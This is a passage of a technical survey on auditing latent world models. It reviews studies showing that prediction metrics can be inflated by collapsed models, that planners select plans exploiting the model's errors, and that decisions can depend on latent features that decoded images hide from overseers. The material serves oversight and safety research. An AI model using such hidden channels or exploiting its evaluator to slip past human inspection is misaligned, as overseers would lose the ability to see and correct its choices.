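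$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e\|z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e\|z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\|^2}.$$

The scale is the same as for a probe's $R^2$, with 100 per cent for perfect prediction.

A collapsed model can score well because LRC compares predictions only with the output of the model's own encoder. Suppose the encoder keeps the arm's position and drops the block. The arm goes where the actions send it, so its position is easy to predict, and LRC may be close to 100 per cent even though the model can't predict anything about the block. (If the encoder maps every scene to exactly the same numbers, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.) Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fit probes for the physical state, which test the second condition.

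Raw prediction error is even easier to lower without improving the model, since it falls whenever the latent values shrink. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the regularizer that keeps LeWorldModel from collapsing. The model's prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its success rate also fell on every task.

Like other averages, LRC can stay high when the model loses track of a single object. If a block in the scene accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in the latent state, a model that predicts everything else perfectly but does no better on the block than guessing its average still scores 95 per cent. For an object that matters, the auditor should apply a probe to the predicted states and compare the position it decodes with the real one.

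A low LRC isn't conclusive either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran a planner on the true simulator and damaged one part at a time. Adding noise to the transitions lowered both LRC and reward, though probes still recovered the state perfectly. When they instead added noise to the encoder and kept the transitions exact, LRC collapsed but the reward could stay high.

### High reward from poor rollouts

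The main experiment covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. CartPole is the same task with the pole hinged to a moving cart. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm brings its fingertip to a target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model on camera images and, separately, on the simulator's true state, with four random seeds each. They tested the rollouts on 1,000 episodes per task, each with 100 steps of random actions. For DreamerV3, whose predictions are random draws, they averaged 500 rollouts.

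On CartPole, the models that received the true state, including velocities, did well:

| Model, trained on true states | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |

With images as input, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps was only 29.6 per cent. Its typical error at that point was 84 per cent of the error from always guessing the average latent state, compared with 16 per cent for the version trained on true states. Image-trained TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 agents could solve the tasks despite very low LRC. On CartPole, by contrast, LeWorldModel's LRC after 10 steps was 96.7 per cent, but its reward was only 151, a fifth of what it earned from true states.

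Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two reasons why the task-trained agents do well despite poor rollouts. Training on reward may allow shortcuts that work for the task without modelling the physics, or the policy and value networks may hold their own predictive information that makes up for the predictor's errors. Both agents also correct course at every step, DreamerV3 from a new camera image and TD-MPC2 by replanning, which probably helps. MuZero also plays well although its long rollouts are inaccurate.

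LeWorldModel's search relies only on the rollouts. Swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps, so accuracy over 10 steps isn't enough. The search can't be the whole problem, because the version trained on true states scored 757 with the same kind of planner.

A decoded DreamerV3 rollout may therefore be wrong even when the agent behaves well. If the decoded images show the pole falling but the real agent keeps it upright, the auditor has found a fault in the predictor but has learned little about whether the agent is safe to run. Good behaviour is also little evidence that the rollout is right, so the auditor has to test the two separately. LeWorldModel uses its rollouts to choose a plan, so a wrong rollout affects its behaviour much more directly.

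The comparison between models isn't quite even, because half of LeWorldModel's training episodes came from the same kind of random actions as the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own play. This may explain part of the gap, though the versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 that received true states also learned from their own play and scored above 95 per cent. The abstract's conclusion that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully is also too strong, because LeWorldModel trained on true states comes close to doing so on CartPole.

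Velocity explains part of the difference between training on images and training on true states. Probes on the latent states read velocities less accurately than positions, especially in the image-trained models. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-trained models the true velocities at the start of each rollout, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent. LeWorldModel also improved, but DreamerV3 didn't, perhaps because its encoder received the velocities during training and its predictor didn't. An auditor can easily miss a velocity error in decoded frames, because the first frame looks right and the objects then drift from their real paths. A velocity probe on the last state before the rollout would detect the error sooner.

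### Nudging a pendulum

A model may follow recorded trajectories closely because it has memorized similar ones. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Recovered or Memorized?* with 35 TD-MPC2 models on the pendulum task, five for each of seven training settings. They compared each model's rollouts with those of several simple baselines, including a memorizer that looks up the most similar recorded state and continues from there. Their score measures how closely a predicted path follows the real one, allowing for differences in timing.

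After 10 steps, the models beat the best baseline in all seven settings, and six of the differences were statistically significant. After 25 steps, none of the differences were statistically significant, and average scores ranged from −0.56 to 0.11, where 0 is the score for predicting that the pendulum doesn't move.

Francisco and colleagues then nudged the models. They replaced part of a latent state with the corresponding part from another state, let the model roll forward, and made the matching change in the simulator. If $\Delta y$ is the change in the simulator's outcome and $\Delta\hat y$ the change in the model's, the relative error is

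$$\frac{\|\Delta\hat y-\Delta y\|}{\|\Delta y\|}.$$

A model that predicts no response to the nudge has an error of exactly 1. After 5 steps, the average errors for the seven settings ran from 0.84 to 1.05, with two above 1. After 10 steps they ran from 1.29 to 1.61, and after 25 steps from 1.73 to 2.27. If a nudge should move the outcome by 10 units, an error of 1.61 means the predicted response is off by about 16 units, so predicting no response would have been more accurate.

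These figures depend heavily on the method, as Francisco and colleagues acknowledge. They translated latent states into observations with a linear map plus an offset, and they nudged only within a subspace chosen by principal component analysis. The model may store the dynamics nonlinearly or outside that subspace. They also tested on unusually fast swings kept out of the training data, and they trained the models on rollouts of only 1, 3 or 5 steps. So the results are a reason for caution about using TD-MPC2 to answer "what if" questions far from its training data, but weaker evidence about its ordinary predictions. Francisco and colleagues suggest that the lack of a decoder may be the cause, but they didn't test a model with one.

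### Ranking the alternatives

A planner compares several actions from the same state, whereas LRC replays only the recorded action. In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) restored a simulator to the same state twice, ran a different block of actions each time, and recorded which outcome was physically closer to the goal. LeWorldModel's cost picked the closer outcome in 61 per cent of cases on TwoRoom, 56 per cent on Push-T and 59 per cent on Cube, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

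When a planner ranks plans badly, the fault may lie in the predictor or in the distance used to score the plans. To separate the two, Min and colleagues took 300 candidate plans for each of 64 starting states per task and carried them all out. They ranked the plans twice with LeWorldModel's distance, once using the predicted final state and once using the encoded real one.

| Task | Rank correlation with physical error, predicted outcome | Rank correlation with physical error, real outcome |
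|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |

On Reacher, the latent distance ranks plans almost perfectly when it has the real outcome, so the predictor is to blame. On Push-T the predictor causes much of the loss, but the distance itself is also imperfect. On Cube, both correlations were close to zero, so a better predictor wouldn't have helped. Across the four tasks, the best 30 plans in one ranking shared between 2.6 and 4.1 plans, on average, with the best 30 in the other, where chance would give 3. (The candidates came from LeWorldModel's own search and may already have been similar, which makes them hard to rank.)

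### When the search selects the model's mistakes

Suppose 300 plans would each leave the block 10 centimetres from its mark, and the model's predictions of that distance are off by a random amount, typically 1 centimetre. The plan that looks best is the one whose distance the model underestimates the most. Its predicted distance is about 7.1 centimetres on average, although the plan is no better than the other 299. The model's predictions are unbiased across all the plans, but its prediction for the chosen plan is nearly 3 centimetres too short.

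Repeated search makes this worse when the errors are systematic. If the model underestimates the cost of one kind of push, those pushes score well, and the cross-entropy method then draws more like them. Average prediction error on recorded data is therefore a poor guide. What limits the damage is the largest error among the plans the search considers, a point that *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) makes central. If no plan's predicted cost $\hat c$ differs from its true cost $c$ by more than $\varepsilon$, then for the chosen plan $\hat a$ and the truly best plan $a^*$,

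$$c(\hat a)\le\hat c(\hat a)+\varepsilon\le\hat c(a^*)+\varepsilon\le c(a^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

A single badly misjudged plan can make $\varepsilon$ large, and the search is likely to find it.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They ran the usual search for 30 rounds and carried out its current plan after every round. On Wall, a task in which an agent has to pass through a door, DINO-WM's plans succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost, which is lower for plans the model rates as better, kept falling throughout.

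They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. For LeWorldModel's usual planner, it was 47 per cent on Reacher, 16 per cent on Cube and 8 per cent on Push-T. When Hegde and colleagues searched over raw actions, success collapsed to between 3 and 8 per cent, which may be an extreme case of the same problem.

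Decoded images are unlikely to expose these failing plans. On Wall, all but one of them had predicted final states as close to the training data as real frames are, and on Cube 95 per cent did. A decoder would probably draw an ordinary scene with the agent at its goal. The nearest-neighbour check on predicted states, which can reveal that a decoder is extrapolating, would not flag these states either. The predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones hardly better than chance.

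Replanning can also hide the fault. The same model reached 88 per cent on Wall when it replanned and each search stopped after 10 rounds. An auditor who sees only that figure wouldn't suspect that a longer search makes the plans worse, which matters if the robot's first bad plan can hurt someone.

On Wall, the cause was an error in the data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, and the model learned both. Its validation loss looked normal, but the model underestimated how far an action moves the agent's position, so the search chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 39 to 82 per cent.

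Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that doesn't change the world model. A small network estimates the total action that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match the estimate. Success rose from 39 to 76 per cent on Wall and from 64 to 79 per cent for LeWorldModel on Cube. Where the search was already sound, the repair brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. It therefore makes sense to run the test first, and about 50 problems were enough to show whether the search was sound. Without a simulator, an auditor can at least log the predicted and achieved cost of every plan the robot carries out. If the achieved cost is consistently higher than predicted, and the gap is larger than for randomly chosen plans, the search is probably selecting plans that exploit the model's errors.

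### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants impossible events, such as an object vanishing, to find out what the infants expect. Researchers test world models in the same way, by showing the model a video of an impossible event and checking whether its prediction error, or surprise, rises. The test needs no decoder and no labels for positions or angles.

LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly for jumps but not for colour changes. Maes and colleagues ran the same tests on PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM's surprise rose significantly for both kinds of change on TwoRoom and Push-T, and less consistently on Cube. DINO-WM also registered both on TwoRoom and Push-T, but neither on Cube. LeWorldModel therefore looks best at distinguishing physical violations from visual ones, although the Push-T comparison is uneven because the agent and the block both jumped while only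 the block changed colour.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on LeWorldModel with 100 events per task. The model's response to colour was much larger than the phrase "not significant" suggests.

| Task | Surprise, normal | Surprise, colour change | Surprise, jump | Jump divided by colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.069 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 1.3 |
| Push-T | 0.010 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
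| Cube | 0.004 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.9 |

A colour change raised surprise to between 23 and 139 times its normal level. On Push-T, Wu and colleagues recoloured the goal region instead of the block, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable on that task. Still, a surprise threshold low enough to catch every jump would probably also flag many harmless colour changes. Wu and colleagues improved the ratio on TwoRoom from 1.3 to 7.5 by also training the model on pairs of different actions from the same state.

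A harder test keeps the motion the same and changes whether it is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stops at the height of the platform, which is impossible over the gap, or keeps falling, which is impossible through the platform. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error for stopping in both cases. The gap result alone would look like an understanding of gravity, but with the platform, the model had a lower error for a ball passing through solid matter than for one that landed. A single error threshold, chosen on separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

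*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) shows a similar reversal in a pair of videos from another benchmark, where three models had a larger error for the possible event. One explanation it offers is that the possible video contained more motion. An auditor should therefore include possible events with as much motion as the impossible ones, and report false alarms along with detections.

The absence of an alarm is reassuring only for objects that a probe can find in the latent state, because a cup missing from that state can vanish from the table without changing the error. Surprise also can't be used to vet a plan in advance, because it depends on the real next image. LeWorldModel predicts one latent state for every five actions, so the arm may carry out up to five more actions before the alarm goes off.

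## Testing whether decisions depend on what the image shows

A decoded image can leave out the one number that decides a plan. Take an invented illustration, with a latent state of only two numbers, $(x,h)$. The number $x$ is higher the nearer the block ends up to its mark, and $h$ is 1 if the push knocks a cup off the table and 0 if it doesn't. The decoder draws only $x$, and the planner's score is

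$$S(x,h)=x-10h.$$

The states $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ produce the same image but score 1 and −9. If push A leads to $(1,0)$ and push B leads to $(1,1)$, the planner scores A ten points higher than B, and an overseer who compares the two images can't see why. Push C leads to $(3,1)$, which produces the best-looking image but scores −7, so the planner rejects it too.

The gradient of the score gives the rate at which the score changes with each latent number. Here it is $(1,-10)$, with a squared length of $1+100=101$. About 99 per cent of that squared length (100/101) comes from the direction that does not affect the image.

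The image can also show details that don't affect the planner's decisions. Suppose the latent state has 100 numbers, the decoder draws all of them correctly, and the score is $x$ alone. The image shows the wood grain, the lamp and the poster on the wall, but the planner would choose the same push if all of these changed. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that a latent state trained only for reconstruction may keep detail of this kind. *CausalDreamer* sorts the variables in the latent state into four groups, according to whether actions can change them and whether they predict reward. In tests, changing only the background mainly affected the groups that don't predict reward. Ordinary models have no such labels, so an auditor has to find out by experiment which parts of the latent state affect decisions.

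### Finding what the image hides

In a real network, the auditor can look for directions like $h$ with the decoder's *Jacobian*, the table $J$ of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number. For a small change $\delta$ to the latent state,

$$D(z+\delta)\approx D(z)+J\delta.$$

A singular value decomposition of $J$ gives a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$ for each. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ changes the image by about $\sigma_i\varepsilon$. Call a direction quiet if its strength is close to zero. If $g$ is the gradient of whatever the planner uses, the hidden share is

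$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{quiet}}(g\cdot v_i)^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

which comes to 100/101 in the two-number example. For LeWorldModel, with its 192 latent numbers, an auditor can approximate $J$ by nudging each number in turn and decoding the result, which takes 193 images.

The quantity to differentiate depends on the planner. For Dreamer, it is the actor's output. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that the same actor works in imagined rollouts and in real operation but encounters different states in each, so the test should cover both. For a planner that compares plans, the score alone can mislead. If the cup will fall whatever the arm does, every plan loses ten points and the choice stays the same. The auditor should instead differentiate the score gap between the chosen plan and a clearly different runner-up with respect to the starting state.

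LeWorldModel's cost also allows a simpler check. The cost is the squared length of the gap between the predicted final state and the goal, so the auditor can split that gap into visible and quiet parts. If the cost is 2.0 and the quiet part accounts for 1.5, three quarters of the cost comes from differences that the image hardly shows.

The hidden share depends on the units of the latent numbers. If the model stored $h$ on a scale from 0 to 100, the score would be $x-0.1h$ and the hidden share would drop from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, although the model would behave exactly as before. The auditor can fix this by first rescaling the latent state so that real states vary equally in every direction. LeWorldModel's regularizer already pushes its states towards this. The hidden share then measures how much of the ordinary variation in the score comes from things the image does not show, but it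 can understate a rare hazard. If the cup falls in one future in a hundred and $x$ has a standard deviation of 1, the share is only about half, although a falling cup still lowers the score by ten points. The auditor should therefore report the largest effect as well as the share.

Small objects contribute little to a sum over pixels, such as Dreamer's reconstruction loss, so a threshold on change across the whole image may class an object as hidden when a viewer would see it immediately. Applying the threshold to the most changed patch avoids this.

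The block's speed may be invisible in the first frame but obvious five frames later, so the auditor should decode several steps of the rollout and put all their pixels into one Jacobian. Yao and colleagues derive a formula in which a small edit is multiplied by the predictor's derivatives at each step of the rollout, which can shrink the edit, enlarge it or change its direction. They also warn that such derivatives don't hold where a model samples discrete codes, as Dreamer does. In that case, the auditor can swap codes one at a time. The DreamerV3 they tested has 32 codes with 16 options each, which makes 480 single swaps, few enough to decode them all.

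A latent state with more numbers than the decoded image has colour values must have hidden directions. RoboJEPA's has 268,800 more, so when a decoder draws one frame from it, small changes in at least that many independent directions don't show in the image.

Derivatives describe only tiny steps, so the auditor still has to move the state along a quiet direction by about the distance between two real neighbouring states, decode it to confirm that the image has stayed the same, and run the planner again. The auditor can also test without derivatives by searching recorded data for pairs of real states whose decoded images nearly match but whose plans differ. Both states come from camera images, so neither is an unnatural product of editing, though the recordings may contain no such pair for a rare hazard. In either test, a different plan shows that something hidden affects planning but doesn't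 identify it. Looking at the original camera images for states at the two ends of the direction is a good way to find out what it is.

### Editing something the image shows

The 100-number example passes the Jacobian test because the image shows everything the planner uses. To discover that the planner ignores the poster or the block, an auditor has to change that object and check whether the planner's decisions change.

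1. Choose a fact that the image shows and that ought to change the plan. Moving the block from the right of the arm to the left ought to. Moving it by a centimetre may not.
2. Make the edit. The best source is a twin scene, which is the same scene with only the block moved. Encode it and use the resulting latent state. A simulator can produce twins exactly. Without one, shift the state along the direction in which a probe reads the block's position.
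3. Decode the edited state, and apply probes that played no part in the edit. The block should have moved and the arm should not.
4. Plan from both states with the same random draws. LeWorldModel's search is random, so a new draw can change the plan without any edit.
5. Plan from the unedited state with several other draws, to measure how much the plan varies anyway.
6. Check that the plan changed in the right way. If the block is now on the left, the arm should go left.

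At the start of a plan, an auditor can run this test by moving the real block and watching the robot. Editing the latent state becomes useful later in a rollout, where no camera image exists, and for scenes that nobody wants to stage, such as a hand in the path of the arm.

If the plan stays the same, it may not depend on the block, or the edit may have missed some of the places where the network stores the block's position. Joseph and colleagues could read the direction of motion from V-JEPA 2 in dozens of separate ways, and an edit along one probe's direction would leave most of those copies in place. In Dreamer, the actor uses both the codes $z_t$ and the memory $h_t$, and an edit to $z_t$ leaves $h_t$ unchanged. Swapping in the state from a twin scene replaces every copy at once, provided the auditor has also run the twin scene's earlier frames through the memory.

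### Which controls the edits need

A planner may respond to any disturbance, so the first control is a random edit of equal size. This control is fairly weak because, in a space of 192 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 1/192 of its squared length along any particular direction. It will therefore usually change the plan less than an edit aimed at something the model represents. A stricter control edits another visible fact by the same amount. If changing the colour of the table alters the plan as much as moving the block, the test hasn't shown that the plan depends on the block specifically.

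Edits should also stay near real states. The midpoint between a state with the block on the left and one with the block on the right may not correspond to any arrangement of the table, so the planner's response to it is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. The nearest-neighbour check for predicted states works for edited ones too. Finally, the test needs an edit that should certainly change the plan, such as replacing the whole latent state with one from a very different scene. If the plan still doesn't change, the planner may not be using the part that the auditor edited.

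In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes to IRIS on the Atari game *Breakout*, then shifted the hidden state in layer 5 of its transformer along the probe directions for the ball and the paddle. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions of the next image tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every property tested. Zhang concludes that the model uses its representations of the ball and the paddle. But larger shifts in almost any direction change the output more, so this conclusion needs a comparison with random directions, which Zhang does not report.

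The difference between the two edits is better evidence. At the same length, the paddle edit changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball edit (KL divergences of 0.033 and 0.002). Replacing the one token that covers the score and some bricks had a much larger effect than either edit. It gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

Zhang reports probes of DIAMOND but no interventions, though the probes suggest where an intervention could work. At the narrowest point of the network, a linear probe predicts the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.81. In one later stage, a linear probe has an $R^2$ of −0.27 and a nonlinear probe 0.91, so a linear edit there would probably not move the ball.

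Zhang measured changes in predicted tokens, but a changed prediction may not change the policy's action. This is easy to check in IRIS because the policy reads the decoded image. An auditor could decode the tokens the model predicts with and without the edit, give both images to the policy, and see whether it chooses a different action.

### Do edits to a world model last?

An edit that disappears after one step can hardly affect a plan that looks fifteen steps ahead. In *RolloutFaith* (September 2026), Yao and colleagues tested how long edits last in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on Crafter, Cartpole and CoinRun. They chose 229 moments at which to make an edit, drawn from 133 separate episodes or game levels, and tested each on all three models with three random seeds, for a total of 2,061 cases.

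In each case the model receives real frames and then makes four predictions on its own. The experimenters edit its internal state once, while it produces the next frame, and let it run for eight more steps. An unedited copy runs alongside with the same actions and random noise. The score measures how well the predicted images match the real ones, using the overlap of the cart and pole with their true outline, the share of correct tiles in Crafter, or the share of correct terrain in CoinRun.

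Yao and colleagues made two kinds of edit. The first, the reference patch, replaces the model's internal activation with the one it would have computed from the real observation. This shows how much a good edit could achieve there, but it requires knowing the correct activation. The second kind uses ten editors that are fitted to training examples to estimate the correction. The simplest adds the average correction. Others follow probe directions, use regression, learn a small subspace to edit, or move along paths between real training states.

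| Model and task | Reference patch, edited frame | Reference patch, next 8 frames | Best fitted editor, next 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | +15.23 | +10.76 | +0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | +5.97 | +9.01 | +0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | +7.62 | +4.14 | +2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | +2.71 | +1.24 | +0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | +0.52 | +0.92 | +3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | +1.06 | +1.20 | +0.38 |
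| STORM, Crafter | +8.32 | +3.62 | +2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | +12.05 | +8.90 | +0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | +6.17 | +3.35 | +0.44 |

Gains are in percentage points over the untouched copy and are comparable only within one task. The reference patch improved the later predictions in all nine combinations and beat the best fitted editor in eight. The exception was DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where LoReFT, an editor that learns a small subspace, gained 3.22 points. A random edit of the same size gained 0.24, so the size of the edit doesn't explain LoReFT's gain. In five of the nine combinations, the reference patch's average benefit shrank as the rollout went on.

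With only 15 to 36 training events per task, the fitted editors generalized poorly. Of 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on new episodes than on the validation set, and 25 went from helping to harming. Staying near real states keeps an edit plausible but doesn't make it correct. Even the editor that moves between real training states lowered DIAMOND's score on Cartpole by 2.94 points.

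To find out why an edit failed, Yao and colleagues rescaled the reference patch to the length of the fitted edit, keeping the patch's direction. On STORM with Crafter, LoReFT lowered the score by 1.07 points, but the rescaled patch raised it by 3.43, so LoReFT's edit had the wrong direction. On DIAMOND with Crafter, the rescaled patch gained 0.48 points, compared with 10.76 at full length, so most of the shortfall came from the edit being too small. An auditor whose edit leaves a plan unchanged should run the same comparison before concluding that the planner ignores the fact.

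The reference also has to come from the current step. On DreamerV3 with Crafter, the correct patch produced a gain of 2.71 points on the edited frame, while a patch from eight steps earlier, almost exactly as large, produced a loss of 0.48.

### Where the effect of an edit travels

Yao and colleagues then traced how the edits persisted. One step after the edit, they restored one part of the model's state to its untouched value, and measured how much of the gain remained 9 to 24 steps after the edit. These are the results for the reference patch on Cartpole:

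| Model | Gain with no restoration | After restoring the newest frame or codes | After restoring the older frames or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | +12.88 | −1.20 | +11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | +1.22 | +1.09 | +0.12 |
| STORM | +5.54 | +2.44 | +2.74 |

In DIAMOND the effect passes through the newest generated frame, in DreamerV3 through the recurrent memory, and in STORM through both. The evidence is weaker than this clean pattern suggests, because a half-restored state is a mixture that the model would not normally produce. The difference between restorations after meaningful edits and restorations after random edits was statistically clear in five of twelve cases, and was strongest for DreamerV3's memory on Cartpole.

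When DreamerV3's codes were edited, the memory carried the edit forward, so changing the codes again one step later would do little to undo it. An auditor who wants to know whether a remembered object affects Dreamer's actions should therefore edit the memory, even if the decoded image barely changes.

Yao and colleagues also trained a version of LoReFT on the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. This version beat the original in three of nine combinations on the edited frame, in five over the next eight frames, and in six at the end of a 24-step rollout. For DIAMOND on Cartpole, it gained 3.24 points over the eight frames, compared with 0.32 for the original. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, it made the later frames worse.

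The comparison so far covers only predicted images. The edited and untouched copies carry out the same actions, which makes their predictions comparable but prevents the edit from affecting the planner's choices. An edit that repairs the image of the cart might not change which action is chosen. With one change to the setup, the auditor could test this by letting Dreamer's actor choose its own actions in both copies after the edit, with the same random noise, and recording the first step at which the actions differ.

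Yao and colleagues originally included *Breakout* in the study but dropped it because of how rarely their detector found the ball in some models' predicted frames. It found the ball in 86.4 per cent of DIAMOND's frames, 5.1 per cent of STORM's (whose training run had been interrupted) and none of DreamerV3's 1,992. An auditor therefore could not edit the ball in DreamerV3's predicted images to test whether decisions depend on it. The ball might still be in the latent state, but only a probe or a search through the hidden directions could find it there.

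### Does generated video drive the robot's actions?

World action models generate future video and robot actions together, so experimenters can remove or damage the video and measure how the actions change. In most of these models, the part that generates actions uses internal features of the video rather than finished pixels.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a model that does not generate future video at run time. It succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks. Two variants that generated future video reached 90.6 and 91.3 per cent. Another variant started from the same pretrained video generator but was not trained to predict video on robot data, and it reached 83.8 per cent. Including video prediction in the training on robot data evidently helped, but generating video at run time seemed to add nothing.

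The averages hide large effects on single tasks. In *Utility-WAM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights with and without the generated future. With the future, average success on RoboTwin fell by 0.8 points, and 26 of the 50 tasks changed by at most one point. But success fell by 54 points at pressing a stapler and by 34 points at placing a can in a basket. On those two tasks, the generated future clearly affected the actions and made them worse. In LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, the future raised success on long tasks by 2.4 points. An auditor should therefore test each task that matters and not rely on a benchmark average.

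The test setting matters as much as the task. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared two models that differ only in whether the action part has access to the predicted future. In familiar LIBERO scenes, the two scored almost the same, at 97.8 and 96.9 per cent. When cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions changed, the model with access scored 67.7 per cent and the other 53.8. On tasks for which the models had seen videos but no actions, the scores were 69.9 and 5.9 per cent.

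Zhou and colleagues then stopped their model after the first of the ten passes it normally takes to turn noise into a future. At that pass, its input for the future was still pure noise. In four settings on one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the model without a future by 8.2 to 89.8 points, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8. The first pass through the video network strongly affects the action, but the finished video, which an overseer would watch, adds almost nothing. This is a real case of the two-number example, in which the planner depends on something that no image shows.

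Other teams corrupted or replaced the predicted future rather than removing it. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed noise into the generated future and, separately, reversed the order of its two segments. In *Forward Dynamics Models*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added noise halfway through generation. *Z-sight* (2026) replaced the predicted future either with noise or with features of the present frame, the latter simulating a scene in which nothing moves.

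| Study | Change to the future | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Noise mixed in, at strengths up to 0.5 | Actions change by less than 1 per cent |
| Tang and colleagues | Order reversed, familiar scenes | Actions change by about 2 per cent, success falls by 6 to 11 per cent |
| Tang and colleagues | Order reversed, unfamiliar scenes | Actions change by 13 to 14 per cent, success falls by 24 to 32 per cent |
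| Ma and colleagues | Noise added, strongest setting | Action error rises by 0.2 to 5.5 per cent |
| *Z-sight* | Present frame in place of the future | Action error rises by 28.3 per cent |
| *Z-sight* | Pure noise, at the setting for pure noise | LIBERO success falls from 97.7 to 96.5 per cent |
| *Z-sight* | Pure noise, at the setting for a partly finished prediction | LIBERO success falls from 97.7 to 75.2 per cent |

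Tang and colleagues conclude that policies rely on the order of events in the generated future and largely tolerate damage to its exact content. The two noise results from *Z-sight* suggest another reading. These models learn from futures at many noise levels, so they can probably discount a future that they know to be noisy. When the setting tells the model to expect a partly finished prediction, the same noise does far more harm. Adding noise may therefore understate how far a robot would follow a clear but false future. Reversing the order has the opposite weakness, since a film running backwards is unlike anything in training and some of the response may be to its strangeness. (*Z-sight* also includes a test on a real robot, where noise cut success from 90 to 60 per cent, but with ten trials that is a difference of three.)

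Ma and colleagues measured error against a human demonstration, but this measure can miss an effect. If the demonstrator went around a cup on the left, and damage to the video makes the robot swing wider on the same side, the error may hardly change. Comparing the robot's actions with and without the damage measures the effect more directly.

Sometimes a model's architecture is enough to show, without an experiment, that its decisions don't depend on the image. In the model that Ma and colleagues propose, the video part reads features from the action part, and nothing flows back, so damaging the video does not change the actions at all. On five real-robot tasks, this model succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for a version with the connection reversed. The video can still show the outcome the model predicts for its action, but correcting the video would not change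 what the robot does.

Auditors need to check which direction of dependence a test measures. *Magic-W0* (2026) replaced the action input with one from another example and left the scene unchanged. All three of the model's predictions about the world changed, and the error of one rose by as much as 73.5 per cent. This shows that the predictions depend on the action, as they should in a world model, but not that the action depends on the predictions.

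An auditor can test whether a robot's decisions depend on the generated future by replacing that future with a clear and plausible one from a twin scene. For example, the real block might be on the right, while the replacement shows the arm pushing a block on the left. The camera image, the instruction and the random noise stay the same. If the robot still reaches right, the generated future has little influence on this choice, however convincing the video looks.

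## Having people judge imagined futures

A probe tests only for facts that someone chose in advance, but a person watching a decoded rollout can notice a hazard that nobody listed. If the arm is about to push the block into a lit candle, an overseer will object without needing to train a candle detector. Overseers can also label such scenes, and an agent can learn from the labels about dangers it has never encountered.

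### Labelling accidents before they happen

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues proposed a method for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). For the arm and the block, it would work like this.

1. Record the arm moving about, and fit a world model to the recordings.
2. Search the world model for imagined trajectories that are worth a person's time.
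3. Ask the person to label every step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train a *reward model*, here a group of classifiers, to predict the labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the reward model favours and avoids, then plan with it.

Step 2 looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ estimates how useful a label would be, $p$ is the trajectory's probability under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$ and generate one trajectory with each in every round.

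| What $J$ favours | Why a label helps | Example with the arm and the block |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the classifiers | It is likely to change the reward model | The block hangs half over the table's edge |
| High predicted reward | It exposes behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours | The gripper covers the mark and the block lies elsewhere |
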